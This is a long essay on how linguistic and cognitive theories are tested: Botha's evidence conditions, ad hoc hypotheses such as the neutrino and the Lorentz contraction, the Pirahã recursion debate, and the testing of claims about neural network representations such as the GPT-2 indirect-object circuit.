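Sinclair (1996), in *External Linguistic Evidence*, distinguishes linguists who rule out external evidence, those who permit it without giving it special status, and those who require it. Chomsky permitted it and Botha required it. Katz ruled it out, even for linguists who take grammar to be psychological. He argued that reaction times and errors "reflect aspects of the way speakers exercise their knowledge", not the knowledge itself, and that linguists should ignore them when constructing a grammar and rely on speakers' intuitions.

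Errors can be evidence of how someone calculates. If a tired accountant often forgets to carry a digit when she adds figures, she is probably adding column by column and not counting on her fingers. We do not conclude from her errors that she has a different concept of addition, so someone who only wants to know what addition is can ignore them.

Botha pointed out that Katz's position leaves the psychological linguist with the same evidence as the Platonist. Katz had anticipated this, arguing that the two would interpret the evidence differently, since only the psychological linguist takes intuitions to be about something mental. Botha answered that Katz had not shown that this difference would affect the results. Katz later became a Platonist, and his restriction on evidence makes better sense on that view.

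Intuitions are also less independent of performance than Katz's argument requires. Thomas Bever's sentence "The horse raced past the barn fell" sounds ungrammatical to most people at first because they take "raced" for the main verb, but it is grammatical and has the same structure as "The horse ridden past the barn fell". Katz and Bever had themselves argued that some judgements reflect such habits of perception. A linguist who uses a judgement as evidence about a grammar must therefore assume something about how people arrive at judgements, and that assumption is also a bridge theory, though Botha demanded one only for external evidence.

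Botha's argument relied on Popper's falsificationism, but Sinclair concluded that rejecting this standard does not by itself entitle a linguist to ignore external evidence. Sinclair reached this conclusion using Laudan's account of science, which judges theories by the problems they solve, minus the difficulties they create. On that account, once any theory in a field solves a problem, the problem counts against every rival that does not solve it. So if one theory of the mental grammar explained how children make mistakes or how aphasia affects speech, linguists defending rival theories could not dismiss those facts as irrelevant.

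### The derivational theory of complexity

Psychologists had already tried a bridge theory in the 1960s. Chomsky's early grammars derived complicated sentences from simpler structures by operations called *transformations*. "The boy has hit the ball" needed no optional transformation, "The ball has been hit by the boy" needed one, and "The ball has not been hit by the boy" needed two. According to the *derivational theory of complexity*, each extra transformation makes a sentence harder to process.

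In 1965 Harris Savin and Ellen Perchonock tested this by measuring how much room a sentence takes up in memory. They read people a sentence followed by eight unrelated words and asked them to repeat the sentence exactly and then as many of the words as they could. If people store a sentence as a simple core plus a note of each transformation, more transformations should leave room for fewer words.

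| Type of sentence | Optional transformations | Average number of words recalled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active statement | 0 | 5.3 |
| Yes-or-no question | 1 | 4.7 |
| Passive | 1 | 4.6 |
| Negative | 1 | 4.4 |
| Negative passive | 2 | 3.5 |

The effects even seemed to add up. Recall fell by 0.7 of a word for the passive, 0.9 for the negative, and 1.8 for the two together. Sentence length could not explain all of this, since "Has the boy hit the ball?" has as many words as the statement.

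But these sentences also differ in meaning, and later experiments separated meaning from transformations. In 1966 Dan Slobin asked people whether sentences matched pictures. Passives took longer than actives when either party could have done the action, as in "The cat is being chased by the dog". They took little or no extra time when only one could, as in "The flowers are being watered by the girl". Both passives involve the same transformation, so the transformation could not have caused the extra time. Other pairs showed no difference where the theory predicted one. For example, "John phoned the girl up" needed a transformation that "John phoned up the girl" did not, yet people found it no harder. In a 1974 textbook, Jerry Fodor, Bever and Merrill Garrett reviewed the evidence and judged that the theory had failed.

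Researchers then disagreed about what the failure had refuted. Fodor, Bever and Garrett kept the grammar's sentence structures but doubted that listeners carry out its transformations. They proposed that listeners use quick perceptual strategies instead. Bresnan concluded that the grammar was at fault, and treated the passive as information stored with each verb rather than as a transformation. Her bridge theory, as Botha reports it, included the assumption that "it is easier for us to look something up than to compute it". With these changes, her grammar no longer predicted that every passive should take longer to understand.

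Robert Berwick and Amy Weinberg defended transformations in the 1980s by rejecting another of the derivational theory's assumptions, that the mind performs its operations one at a time. If it can perform several at once, a sentence with three transformations need not take longer to process than a sentence with one. Chomsky had written in 1965 that a grammar does not describe the steps by which a speaker produces a sentence, and on that reading the experiments had never tested the grammar.

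The assumptions about memory and timing had little independent support in the 1960s, so it was reasonable to blame them for the later failures before blaming the grammar. But a linguist who does so can't consistently count Savin and Perchonock's results as evidence for transformations, because that interpretation relies on the same assumptions.

### Sentence structure in brain recordings

Experimenters have since come closer to finding the electrical pattern that Chomsky imagined. In 2016 Nai Ding and colleagues played Mandarin sentences to listeners at four syllables a second, with no pauses or changes of pitch to mark where a phrase ended. Every sentence had a two-syllable noun phrase followed by a two-syllable verb phrase, so listeners heard two phrases and one sentence each second. Magnetic recordings of their brain activity showed rhythms at all three rates. English speakers who knew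 no Chinese showed only the syllable rhythm, so the slower rhythms were not in the sound itself.

Ding and colleagues interpreted the slower rhythms as evidence that the brain builds phrases and sentences. In 2018, Stefan Frank and Jinbiao Yang proposed a rival explanation. They simulated the experiment, representing each word by a list of numbers calculated from the words it tends to appear with, and included no information about phrases. The simulation produced the same rhythms. The sentences all followed one pattern, so similar kinds of words recurred at regular intervals, and a brain that responded only to individual words would show those rhythms too.

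Amelia Burroughs, Nina Kazanina and Conor Houghton tried to distinguish between the two explanations in 2021. They played English speakers sequences such as "cold food loud room", in which every pair of words makes a phrase, and "rough give ill tell", in which adjectives and verbs alternate but make no phrases. Only the sequences with phrases produced a rhythm at the rate of the pairs. This counts against the idea that regularly alternating kinds of word are enough to produce the rhythm. But the rhythm was weaker when the phrases were of different kinds, as in "that word send less", which one would not expect if the rhythm reflected only phrases.

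These recordings are the type of evidence that Botha asked for, because a Platonist has no use for them. They also show how specific a bridge theory has to be. The original result fit both the claim that the brain responds to sentence structure and a theory without sentence structure. The two could be tested against each other only after someone worked out what each implied about pairs of words that make no phrase. The experiments concern phrases that people hear, so none of them bears on whether the violin sentence contains a clause that nobody pronounces.

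### Whether data can test a claim they helped to build

Botha's Novelty Condition is in line with William Whewell's nineteenth-century view that a theory earns special credit by predicting facts that nobody knew. John Stuart Mill replied that such predictions were "well calculated to impress the uninformed", and that a fact supports a theory equally well whether it is discovered before or after the theory is proposed. John Maynard Keynes later called the special value of prediction "altogether imaginary".

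The philosopher John Worrall has argued that whether a fact supports a theory depends on whether scientists used it to construct the theory, not on when they learned it. The wave theory of light, for example, does not specify the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp. A physicist can find it by shining the light through two slits and measuring the distance between the bright stripes. The measured distance supports that wavelength if one already accepts the wave theory, but it does not support the theory itself, because almost any distance would have given some wavelength. The physicist can test the theory by using this wavelength to predict the result of a different experiment.

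The neutrino case illustrates this well. Physicists who thought that neutrinos change type could adjust their theory to account for the two thirds of the expected neutrinos that Davis's detector missed, so his figure did little to support the idea. The theory also required the total number of neutrinos of all three types measured at Sudbury to match Bahcall's prediction, however many had changed type, so adjusting the theory in that way could not have produced the match.

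In 2004, Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober gave a different reason for valuing prediction. Data always contain some noise, and a theory with enough adjustable parts can fit the noise along with the real pattern, which is called *overfitting*. For example, a sufficiently wavy curve will pass through any ten points on a graph, even if they lie near a straight line, but it will usually miss the eleventh. If a theory fitted to half the data predicts the other half, that is good evidence that it was not overfitted. But anyone who can see how a theory was constructed, and can check that its author made proper allowance for complexity, may not need the prediction. In that case, a theory fitted to all the data may even be better, because its author had more data to work with.

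On this view, successful prediction is a sign of a good theory, which weakens the case for a complete ban on testing theories against old data. It also suggests that the ban is most useful when outsiders cannot see how many analyses a linguist tried and rejected before finding one that fitted speakers' judgements. They rarely can, so success with new sentences gives them a check on the analysis that they would not otherwise have.

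Giere's general rule in *Testing Theoretical Hypotheses* is that a good test of a hypothesis is a procedure that is very likely to lead scientists to accept the hypothesis if it is true and to reject it if it is false. These probabilities describe what the procedure will do. Giere thinks a theory of testing should avoid probabilities that the hypothesis itself is true. Under this rule, scientists should neither accept nor reject a hypothesis if no sufficiently good test has been carried out.

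His example is the wave theory of diffraction, the spreading of light around obstacles, which Augustin Fresnel submitted for a prize of the French Academy of Sciences. The theory gave the right pattern for the shadow of a straight edge, but the judges, most of whom believed that light consists of particles, were not convinced. One of them, Siméon Poisson, worked out that the theory implied a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a round disc. Nobody involved seems to have seen such a spot or expected one. François Arago did the experiment, the spot appeared, and Fresnel won the prize.

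Giere argues that the judges were right both times. Fresnel would never have submitted a theory that gave the wrong pattern for a straight edge, so his theory was certain to pass that test even if it was false. He had not used the spot to build his theory, and Poisson had picked it out because it seemed unlikely, so a false theory would probably have failed. The spot would have been just as good a test if an earlier scientist had already seen it, provided Fresnel did not know. If he had known and secretly built his theory to produce it, the judges would have wrongly believed they had a good test.

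The rule leaves out how plausible a hypothesis was before the test. Suppose a test gives the wrong answer 5 per cent of the time, whether a hypothesis is true or false, and scientists use it on a hundred hypotheses, one of which is true. On average it will pass 0.95 true hypotheses and 4.95 false ones, so about one in six of the hypotheses that pass will be true. Giere would have to answer that scientists should demand a much lower error rate in such a field, and he does allow the acceptable risk to vary between fields. But to set that rate, scientists need some idea of how often hypotheses in the field are true.

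Giere also notes that scientists can be justifiably mistaken about whether an experiment is a good test. Davis's detector seemed very unlikely to give a result that contradicted a correct theory of the Sun. It was in fact almost certain to do so because neutrinos change type, but nobody in 1968 had good reason to expect this.

The rule leads to much the same conclusion about the violin sentence as Botha's, without needing his two separate bans. Chomsky chose his analysis to fit the judgements about that sentence, so it would have fitted them whether or not it was correct. New judgements about other sentences could be a good test of the grammar, but not of the claim that the grammar is in the speaker's mind, because the grammar would pass just as easily if the Platonist were right.

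## When a claim may be protected from contrary evidence

In 1979 Botha left open which ways of shielding a claim violate his Protection Condition, but he had worked through an example in 1978, using a rule that the linguist Joseph Emonds proposed in 1976 for all human languages. Botha considered Emonds's proposal some of the best recent work in Chomsky's tradition, so he expected any faults of method in it to appear in weaker work too.

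### A rule for every language

Linguists of the time described many sentences as the result of moving phrases. To turn "The committee approved the plan" into "The plan was approved by the committee", the grammar moves "the plan" into subject position, where English already allows noun phrases. Under Emonds's *structure-preserving constraint*, a phrase can move only into a position where the grammar already allows phrases of that kind. He exempted movements to the top level of a main clause and some small reorderings of adjacent elements.

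The sentence "More important has been the establishment of legal services" is a problem for Emonds's grammar. The usual order is "The establishment of legal services has been more important", so the adjective phrase "more important" has moved into a position that the grammar reserves for noun phrases. The exemption for main clauses would cover this sentence. But Emonds noticed that some speakers sometimes use the same order in subordinate clauses, where the exemption doesn't apply, as in "She argued that more important has been the establishment of legal services".

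Linguists who call a principle universal usually mean that every language obeys it, so one genuine exception in English would refute it. Botha asked how a linguist could deny that an exception was genuine. In the work of Emonds and Chomsky, he found five devices for protecting a principle from apparent exceptions. All five rely on a looser sense of "universal".

### Five ways to save the rule

Emonds answered that speakers break the constraint for emphasis or clarity. On this account, the subordinate clause about legal services is ungrammatical, even if people say it and accept it. Emonds admitted that he could not describe the conditions under which people use ungrammatical sentences. Botha asked which universal constraints speakers can break, and whether anyone could predict when they will. If nobody can, a linguist could attribute any violation of any constraint to emphasis.

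Emonds also allowed the constraint to hold in a weaker sense. English speakers can rearrange "I've sent every letter I ever received to my lawyer" as "I've sent to my lawyer every letter I ever received". In Emonds's grammar, the place after "to my lawyer" is open to clauses and prepositional phrases but not to noun phrases. The noun phrase in this example, however, contains a clause, "I ever received". Emonds amended the constraint to let such a phrase move to a place meant for the kind of phrase it contains, provided the place is at the edge of the clause. Botha asked how far anyone could weaken the constraint before a language no longer obeyed it.

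Emonds cited Classical Arabic as a reason to treat only the *general idea* of the constraint as universal. The verb comes first in Classical Arabic, but in subordinate clauses that begin with *annahu*, a noun phrase can move in front of the verb, where the grammar has no place for one. Emonds suggested that languages may differ in what counts as a main clause, and that Arabic treats these subordinate clauses as main clauses, so his exemption for main clauses covers them. Botha asked how to distinguish the general idea of a universal from its details, and which subordinate clauses a linguist could not reclassify in this way.

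Chomsky had distinguished absolute universals, which no language may violate, from relative ones. A language may have rules that violate a relative universal, but those rules are "costly" and make the language "marked", or unusual. Someone who took Emonds's constraint to be relative could say that English has such a rule for sentences like the one about legal services. Botha asked how marked a language can be and still be a human language. He also asked what would stop a linguist from calling a principle universal if only one language obeyed it and all the others were marked.

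The remaining way to protect a universal is to say that it applies *vacuously*. Chomsky and Morris Halle wrote in 1968 that one of their principles might have nothing to apply to in a language with very simple structures, and that this would be "entirely irrelevant" to whether the principle was universal. A language that never moved phrases would also obey Emonds's constraint vacuously.

Botha found no explicit answers to his questions in the linguists' work. By the usual test, a protective device is objectionable if the claims it allows are obscure, ad hoc or not independently testable. He concluded that all five devices fail, and that on this test the universals they protect are not refutable.

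This is too harsh on two of them. Emonds's constraint is a prohibition, and a language that moves no phrases complies with it, just as someone who owns no car complies with the speed limit. His weaker version is also independently testable, because it implies that a long noun phrase containing neither a clause nor a prepositional phrase cannot move to the end. "I've sent to my lawyer several extremely long and angry letters" should therefore sound wrong. Many speakers would probably accept it, which suggests that length matters more than what the phrase contains. If so, Emonds's amendment is false, but it did not make his constraint untestable.

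### What "ad hoc" means

Botha applied the usual test for whether an assumption is ad hoc, then questioned the test. It comes from Popper, who called an assumption ad hoc if it was introduced to deal with a particular difficulty and could not be tested independently. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper proposed that scientists accept an auxiliary hypothesis only if it makes the whole system more falsifiable. He made an exception for harmless assumptions, such as the assumption that a single measurement was a mistake when nobody can repeat it.

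Popper admitted that logic alone cannot show whether people are treating a system of statements as refutable, because they can always rescue it by adding assumptions or doubting the experimenter. One has to look at how they use the system. He quoted the chemist Joseph Black, who warned that adjusting the conditions "will make almost any hypothesis agree with the phenomena".

Hempel found that there is no precise criterion for ad hoc hypotheses. *Testing hypotheses (cont.)* gives the example of the assumption that phlogiston has negative weight. Chemists had believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, but metals get heavier when they burn. If phlogiston has negative weight, losing it should make a metal heavier. One could say that this assumption has no further test implications, or that it implies that the next piece of metal will gain weight too, so that each new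 piece is another test.

Whether these are new tests or the same test again is a matter of judgement. In *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses*, Schindler discusses a similar example, the creationist's suggestion that God put fossils in the rocks, perhaps to test people's faith. Every fossil found afterwards is consistent with this suggestion, but few people would count the new fossils as independent support.

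Adolf Grünbaum attacked Popper's idea that a good auxiliary hypothesis increases a theory's content. Worrall (2003), in *Adhocness and Content-Increase*, explains Grünbaum's argument using the discovery of Neptune. Before 1846, astronomers combined Newton's laws with the assumption that there were seven planets. They then assumed there were eight. Popper wanted to say that the new system had more content than the old one.

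One natural measure of a theory's content is the set of statements that follow from it. A theory then has more content than another if it implies everything the other implies and more. But the old system implied that there was no planet beyond Uranus, and the new one does not, so neither system's content includes the other's. Comparing their potential falsifiers gives the same result, because seeing an eighth planet would have refuted only the old system. Popper also tried equating a theory's content with its improbability, but he thought that every universal theory has a probability of zero, so all of them would have the same content by this measure.

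Worrall agrees that Popper's definitions fail but thinks the idea behind them can be saved. In practice, astronomers hardly needed a measure of content, because they could see that the new assumption gave them a place to look with a telescope.

Other philosophers have defined "ad hoc" differently. Lakatos, who judged theories by how they develop over time, used the word in three senses. A hypothesis is ad hoc in the first sense if it makes no new predictions, in the second if none of its new predictions have been confirmed, and in the third if it is not part of the research programme's own plan for solving problems. The claim that speakers break Emonds's constraint for unspecified reasons is ad hoc in the first sense. Emonds's amendment about long noun phrases is not, because it makes new predictions.

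Jarrett Leplin proposed in 1975 that a hypothesis is ad hoc only if several conditions hold. One is that scientists have good reason to connect the problem at hand with other unsolved problems, so that solving this one alone does not go deep enough. Schindler objects that a theory may face only one problem and still receive an ad hoc solution. Votsis, in *Ad Hoc Hypotheses and the Monsters within*, objects to Leplin's assumption that all scientists share one concept of ad hocness.

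Laudan calls a change ad hoc if it makes a theory worse at solving problems overall. Sinclair explains that Laudan counts vagueness among the difficulties a theory creates. Saying that speakers break the constraint deals with the sentence about legal services, but it introduces a vague idea about when speakers break constraints. On Laudan's view, the sentence counts against Emonds only if some rival theory explains it. Laudan was generally relaxed about ad hoc changes, and according to Boudry he even suggested that room for them can be a redeeming feature of a theory.

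Schindler proposes that a hypothesis is ad hoc if neither the theory it saves nor accepted background knowledge gives any good reason to believe it. For example, Mercury and Venus never appear far from the Sun in the sky. Ptolemy put the Earth at the centre of the universe, and his followers had to stipulate that the centres of the small circles on which these planets moved always stay in line with the Sun, which nothing else in the system explained. In Copernicus's system, the two planets cannot appear far from the Sun because their orbits lie inside the Earth's.

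These definitions classify real cases differently. Many philosophers think that a hypothesis is ad hoc until it has independent support, so the hypothesis that Neptune existed would have been ad hoc until astronomers saw the planet. Schindler replies that astronomers at the time apparently did not consider it ad hoc. He thinks they were right, because Newton's theory gave them a good reason to expect such a planet.

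Botha concluded from such disagreements that his verdict against the linguists had no solid basis. But his questions do not depend on any definition of "ad hoc". If Emonds could not say what would lead him to give up the idea that speakers break constraints, no evidence could support that idea either.

### Pauli's particle and the shrinking ruler

Botha gives the neutrino, the particle that Davis later tried to count, as an example of an assumption that looked ad hoc but turned out well. In one kind of radioactive decay, a nucleus emits an electron. If nothing else came out, electrons from the same kind of nucleus would all have the same energy, but physicists found energies ranging from almost nothing up to a maximum. Niels Bohr was willing to consider that energy is conserved only on average. In December 1930 Wolfgang Pauli suggested in a letter, as a "desperate remedy", that an unknown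 particle with no electric charge carries away the missing energy.

It was easy to be suspicious of the neutrino, because physicists had proposed it mainly to account for the energy missing from beta decay. In 1934 Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls calculated that it would pass through matter so easily that they saw no practical way to detect it. Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected it in 1956, next to a nuclear reactor in South Carolina that produced enormous numbers of neutrinos.

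Physicists had some evidence for the particle before 1956. If the particle takes whatever energy the electron does not, no electron can have more than the total energy that the decay releases, whereas some electrons could have more if energy is conserved only on average. Measurements in the early 1930s showed a sharp upper limit. Enrico Fermi then used the particle in a theory that predicted how many electrons would have each energy below the limit.

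The contraction hypothesis is a rescue that failed. Physicists in the nineteenth century believed that light travels through a substance called the ether, and that the Earth moves through it. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect this motion by sending light back and forth along two arms at right angles. If both arms have length *L*, light travels at speed *c* and the Earth moves through the ether at speed *v*, the two round trips should take

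along the motion: 2L / (c(1 − v²/c²))

across the motion: 2L / (c√(1 − v²/c²))

If the Earth moves through the ether, light should take slightly longer to make a round trip along the direction of motion than to cover the same distance across it, but Michelson and Morley did not find the difference they expected. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz separately suggested that objects moving through the ether shrink in their direction of motion by the factor √(1 − v²/c²), which would make the two times equal. Schindler quotes Michelson's opinion that the hypothesis "seems rather artificial", and even Lorentz granted that it looked far-fetched at first.

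Popper used the contraction hypothesis as an example of an auxiliary hypothesis with no falsifiable consequences of its own. Grünbaum showed in 1959 that it did have some. The two times are now equal, but both still depend on *v*. If the arms have different lengths, L₁ and L₂, the difference between the times is

2(L₁ − L₂) / (c√(1 − v²/c²))

Popper had claimed that the Lorentz-FitzGerald contraction hypothesis had no falsifiable consequences. But the hypothesis predicts that, in an apparatus with arms of unequal length, the difference between light's travel times along the arms should change as the Earth turns and travels around the Sun, because the Earth's speed through the ether changes. Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike built such an apparatus and reported in 1932 that they had not found the change. Popper conceded his mistake in a footnote, though he still thought the hypothesis less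 testable than Einstein's theory of relativity.

A believer in the ether could reply that moving clocks slow down, just as moving objects contract. With both assumptions, the theory makes the same predictions as special relativity, and no experiment can reveal how fast anything moves through the ether. The ether then adds nothing to the theory's predictions, like the spirit that watches over the box.

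Physicists introduced the neutrino and the contraction hypothesis for similar reasons, and both assumptions seemed contrived. Both satisfied the Protection Condition because they were testable, and the contraction hypothesis failed when experimenters tested it. A rule against contrived assumptions would have excluded the neutrino as well.

In *On Ad Hoc Hypotheses*, Hunt concludes from such cases that the term "ad hoc" is meaningless, since scientists can stop applying it to a hypothesis when new data arrive. That doesn't follow, because the same is true of "unconfirmed", which has a clear meaning. But since new data can change whether the label applies, calling a hypothesis ad hoc is a comment on the evidence so far, which is a poor reason for saying that the hypothesis is not empirical.

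### Recursion and Pirahã

A more recent dispute in linguistics raises the same question. In 2002 Marc Hauser, Chomsky and Tecumseh Fitch proposed that the part of the language faculty found only in humans and only in language consists of *recursion*, the ability to put a phrase inside another of the same kind. In "Mary thinks that John said that it was raining", for example, one sentence contains another, which contains a third. In 2005 the linguist Daniel Everett reported that Pirahã, a language of the Brazilian Amazon, has no sentences inside sentences.

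Everett (2023) describes two scholarly replies to his claims about Pirahã: that they are wrong and that they are irrelevant. Nevins, Pesetsky and Rodrigues (2009), in *Pirahã Exceptionality*, made the first reply, using Everett's own descriptions of the language from the 1980s to argue that he had since misanalysed many of the supposed gaps in its grammar. Everett (2009), in *Pirahã culture and grammar*, answered that his account was accurate and that Pirahã falsifies the one prediction that Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch had made. Pullum (2024), in *Daniel Everett on Pirahã syntax*, judges that attempts to find Pirahã sentences that contradict Everett's account have failed. He also thinks the question matters little to linguistics, and notes that linguists have reported the same properties in many other languages.

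The second reply does not dispute the data. In 2005 Fitch, Hauser and Chomsky wrote that the language faculty provides a set of tools and that a language need not use them all. They compared recursion with vowels. If a language has only three vowels, this does not show that its speakers were incapable of learning one with ten.

Chomsky wrote that the theory of grammar makes various devices available and that languages may choose among them. In 1978, Botha asked what would count against the claim that a device was available to a language that had not chosen it. Decressac (2026) similarly complains in *Recursion and the Pirahã Debate* that a universal is no longer useful if linguists can always reclassify its absence as "non-use rather than counter-evidence".

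Whether the reply is objectionable depends on what Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch were claiming. Emonds's constraint is a prohibition, so a language that never moves phrases cannot violate it. If the claim is that every language must have recursive sentences, one language without them would refute it. Such a language would not contradict the claim that every normal child can learn a language with recursive sentences, because that claim is about people. The 2002 proposal was about the language faculty, so there is a good case that the reply only restates it.

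The claim about children also answers Botha's question. If children from Pirahã families grew up among Portuguese speakers and could not learn the language's subordinate clauses, that would count heavily against the claim. The test is unlikely to settle the dispute, however, because Everett would presumably also expect the children to succeed. He accepts that Pirahã speakers think recursively and tell stories with a recursive structure.

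Someone who replies that a language without recursion is no evidence against the proposal cannot then count each language with recursion as further evidence that recursion is essential to language. Those languages show that their speakers have the ability, which nobody doubted.

### What a defender can say in advance

Popper became interested in how theories are protected from contrary evidence as a young man in Vienna, where he worked with the psychologist Alfred Adler. In 1919 he told Adler about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler immediately used the theory to explain the case, without having seen the child. Popper thought the theory could explain any behaviour. Under the theory, a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who risks his life to save the child both act from feelings of inferiority. The first needs to prove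 that he dares to commit a crime, and the second needs to prove that he dares to rescue the child. Popper proposed that people agree beforehand which observations would refute a theory.

Someone who rescues a claim usually cannot commit to what the rescue predicts before the first awkward result, because that result prompts the rescue, but they can do so before looking at the next one. Emonds's amendment about long noun phrases already specifies what else speakers should accept or reject. The table suggests commitments a linguist could make when using the other devices.

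| Way of saving the constraint | What the linguist could predict | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speakers break it for emphasis | They accept the unusual order more readily where the context calls for emphasis | They accept it just as readily in neutral contexts |
| Only its general idea is universal | Arabic clauses with *annahu* also allow other changes that are possible only in main clauses | They otherwise behave like any subordinate clause |
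| Violations are costly | Few languages have such rules, and children learn them late | Such rules are common, and children learn them early |
| It applies vacuously | The language moves no phrases at all | The language moves phrases into places of the wrong kind |

A claim that allows exceptions can therefore still be empirical, but it helps to say how many exceptions to expect. Suppose a linguist examines ten rules that move phrases, to test whether a constraint makes such rules preserve structure. Without the constraint, each rule has an even chance of preserving structure. One defender of the constraint gives each rule a one in ten chance of being an exception. Another says only that there may be exceptions, and treats every exception rate as equally likely. For each defender, the table gives the probability of each result on their view, divided by its probability without the constraint.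 A figure above 1 supports that defender's view, and a figure below 1 counts against it.

| Result | Defender who predicts one exception in ten | Defender who gives no rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nine rules preserve structure | 40 | 9 |
| Five rules preserve structure | 0.006 | 0.4 |

The defender who names a rate gains over four times as much support from the good result as the other defender does. The bad result nearly refutes the first defender's claim but only slightly weakens the other's.

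Scientists seem to accept rescues on similar terms. In *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness*, Schindler surveyed 492 scientists and 86 philosophers about ad hoc hypotheses. About a quarter of the scientists and a fifth of the philosophers thought nobody should ever use them. Most said they are acceptable under certain conditions. The conditions scientists mentioned most often included that the hypothesis is testable, that it is temporary, and that its author admits it is ad hoc.

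Of these, "temporary" is the hardest to apply. Physicists detected the neutrino more than 25 years after Pauli's letter proposing it, so a ten-year deadline would have ended the search too early. Defenders are safer naming the result that would make them abandon the rescue than naming a date.

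## What a claim about a neural network's representations predicts

Researchers cannot look inside a speaker's head for an unpronounced clause, but they can record every number in an artificial neural network as it runs, change any of them, and rerun the network on the same input as often as they like. Claims about neural networks are still not easy to test, so lack of access cannot be the only reason that claims about hidden mechanisms are hard to test.

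The numbers inside a neural network have no labels, so researchers have to infer what a pattern of numbers stands for and which algorithm the network is running. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares this with the problem cognitive scientists face in studying the human mind, and warns against "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a network's internal workings.

### What researchers can record and change

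A network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit has an *activation*, a number that it computes from the activations of earlier units. The *weights*, which the network learns in training, determine how strongly one unit affects another. Language models also have *attention heads*, which move information from one word's position in a text to another's. Every head and layer adds its output to a running total, the *residual stream*, and later parts of the network read from it.

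To find out what information the activations contain, researchers often train a separate program, called a *probe*, to predict some property of the input from them. They can also train a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites each pattern of activations as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. These features are often easier to interpret than single units, but they are not the only way to break the activations down, as Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Two autoencoders trained separately can differ in their individual features.

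A *circuit* is a set of parts that work together to produce some behaviour. To find one, researchers use interventions such as *activation patching*. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example in which a researcher runs a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", saves one part's activations, and inserts them into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", that part probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

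The word "feature" causes some confusion because it can mean either something in the activations or the property of the input that goes with it, such as the presence of the Golden Gate Bridge. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends the philosophers' terms *vehicle* for the internal state and *content* for what it stands for. A claim about a representation has to specify both. If a pattern appears whenever a network is shown a cat, its content might be cats or cat-shaped things, and a researcher would have to show the network something like a cat-shaped cushion to find out which.

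### Four meanings of "the network represents X"

"The network represents X" is often too vague to meet Botha's Test Implication Condition, because people use it to make at least four different claims. Hu and colleagues distinguish information that is merely present from information the network uses, a part known only to matter from a part whose role is known, and a list of roles from an account of how they fit together.

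| Claim | Test implication | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X can be decoded from the activations | A probe predicts X on new inputs | The probe does no better than chance |
| The network uses X | Changing the information about X changes the output to match | The output stays the same |
| This part has a particular role | Changing the part affects certain later quantities and not others | It affects the wrong ones |
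| The roles are organised in a particular way | Disabling parts separately and together has the effects that the proposed connections imply | The effects follow another pattern |

A toy network built by Makelov and colleagues shows that a hidden unit can encode information without affecting the output. The network outputs the same number it receives and has three hidden units. The first copies the input but isn't connected to the output. The second is always 0. The third copies the input and passes it to the output. A probe could read the input perfectly from the first unit, yet changing that unit would never change the output.

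Hu and colleagues cite a 2018 study that found the same gap in human brains. Researchers could decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorised the object.

Each test also needs auxiliary hypotheses. A powerful enough probe can compute X itself, so its success does not show that the network has computed X. When researchers disable some attention heads, later parts of the network may compensate, so the output may stay the same even if the network normally uses the information.

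An experiment on zebra finches shows why the third claim needs more evidence than the second. Suddenly silencing one region of a finch's brain disrupts its song, but permanently damaging that region disrupts the song only temporarily. The sudden silencing also disturbed circuits downstream, so its immediate effect was weak evidence of what the region itself does.

For the fourth claim, Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, neurons become active in both halves of its motor cortex. In 2016, Nuo Li and colleagues briefly silenced one half, and its activity soon returned to the earlier pattern. When they silenced both halves, the pattern did not return in time. Each half can apparently keep the plan going and restore it in the other, which silencing either half alone would not have shown.

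### A circuit for choosing a name

The best-studied claim of the fourth kind concerns GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Across 100,000 sentences of this type, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3 per cent of the time.

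Wang and colleagues proposed that the model finds the names in the sentence, rules out any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. They traced this procedure to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. *Duplicate token heads* detect that "John" has occurred before. *S-inhibition heads* pass this information to *name mover heads*, which attend less to "John" and more to "Mary" as a result. The name mover heads copy the name they attend to into the output. Four other groups of heads assist or counteract these.

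If the name mover heads copy names, as this account claims, they should copy whichever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues calculated what each of these heads would write if it attended entirely to one name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the duplicate token heads and their helpers pass on the repeated name itself or the place where it first occurred. When they patched in activations from sentences with the places changed, the model's preference for the right name dropped almost as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads directly. When they changed the repeated name but kept it in the same place, the drop was less than 8 per cent as large. These heads therefore pass on a position, roughly "ignore the second name", which a probe alone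 could not have shown.

To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues measured the *logit difference*, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability the model gives the right name to the probability it gives the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 in the full model. When they replaced the activation of every head outside the circuit with its average, the logit difference was about 3.1, or 87 per cent of the original.

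That result was less decisive than it sounds. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because *backup* heads that normally do something else took over the copying. Yet a simpler circuit without the backup heads matched the full model even more closely than the circuit of 26 did. So the researchers added a harder test. If a circuit includes everything the model uses, disabling the same heads in the circuit and in the full model should have the same effect on both. The effects were nearly equal for heads chosen at random, but when the researchers searched for the sets of heads that produced the largest gap, the two logit differences differed by as much as 3.09.

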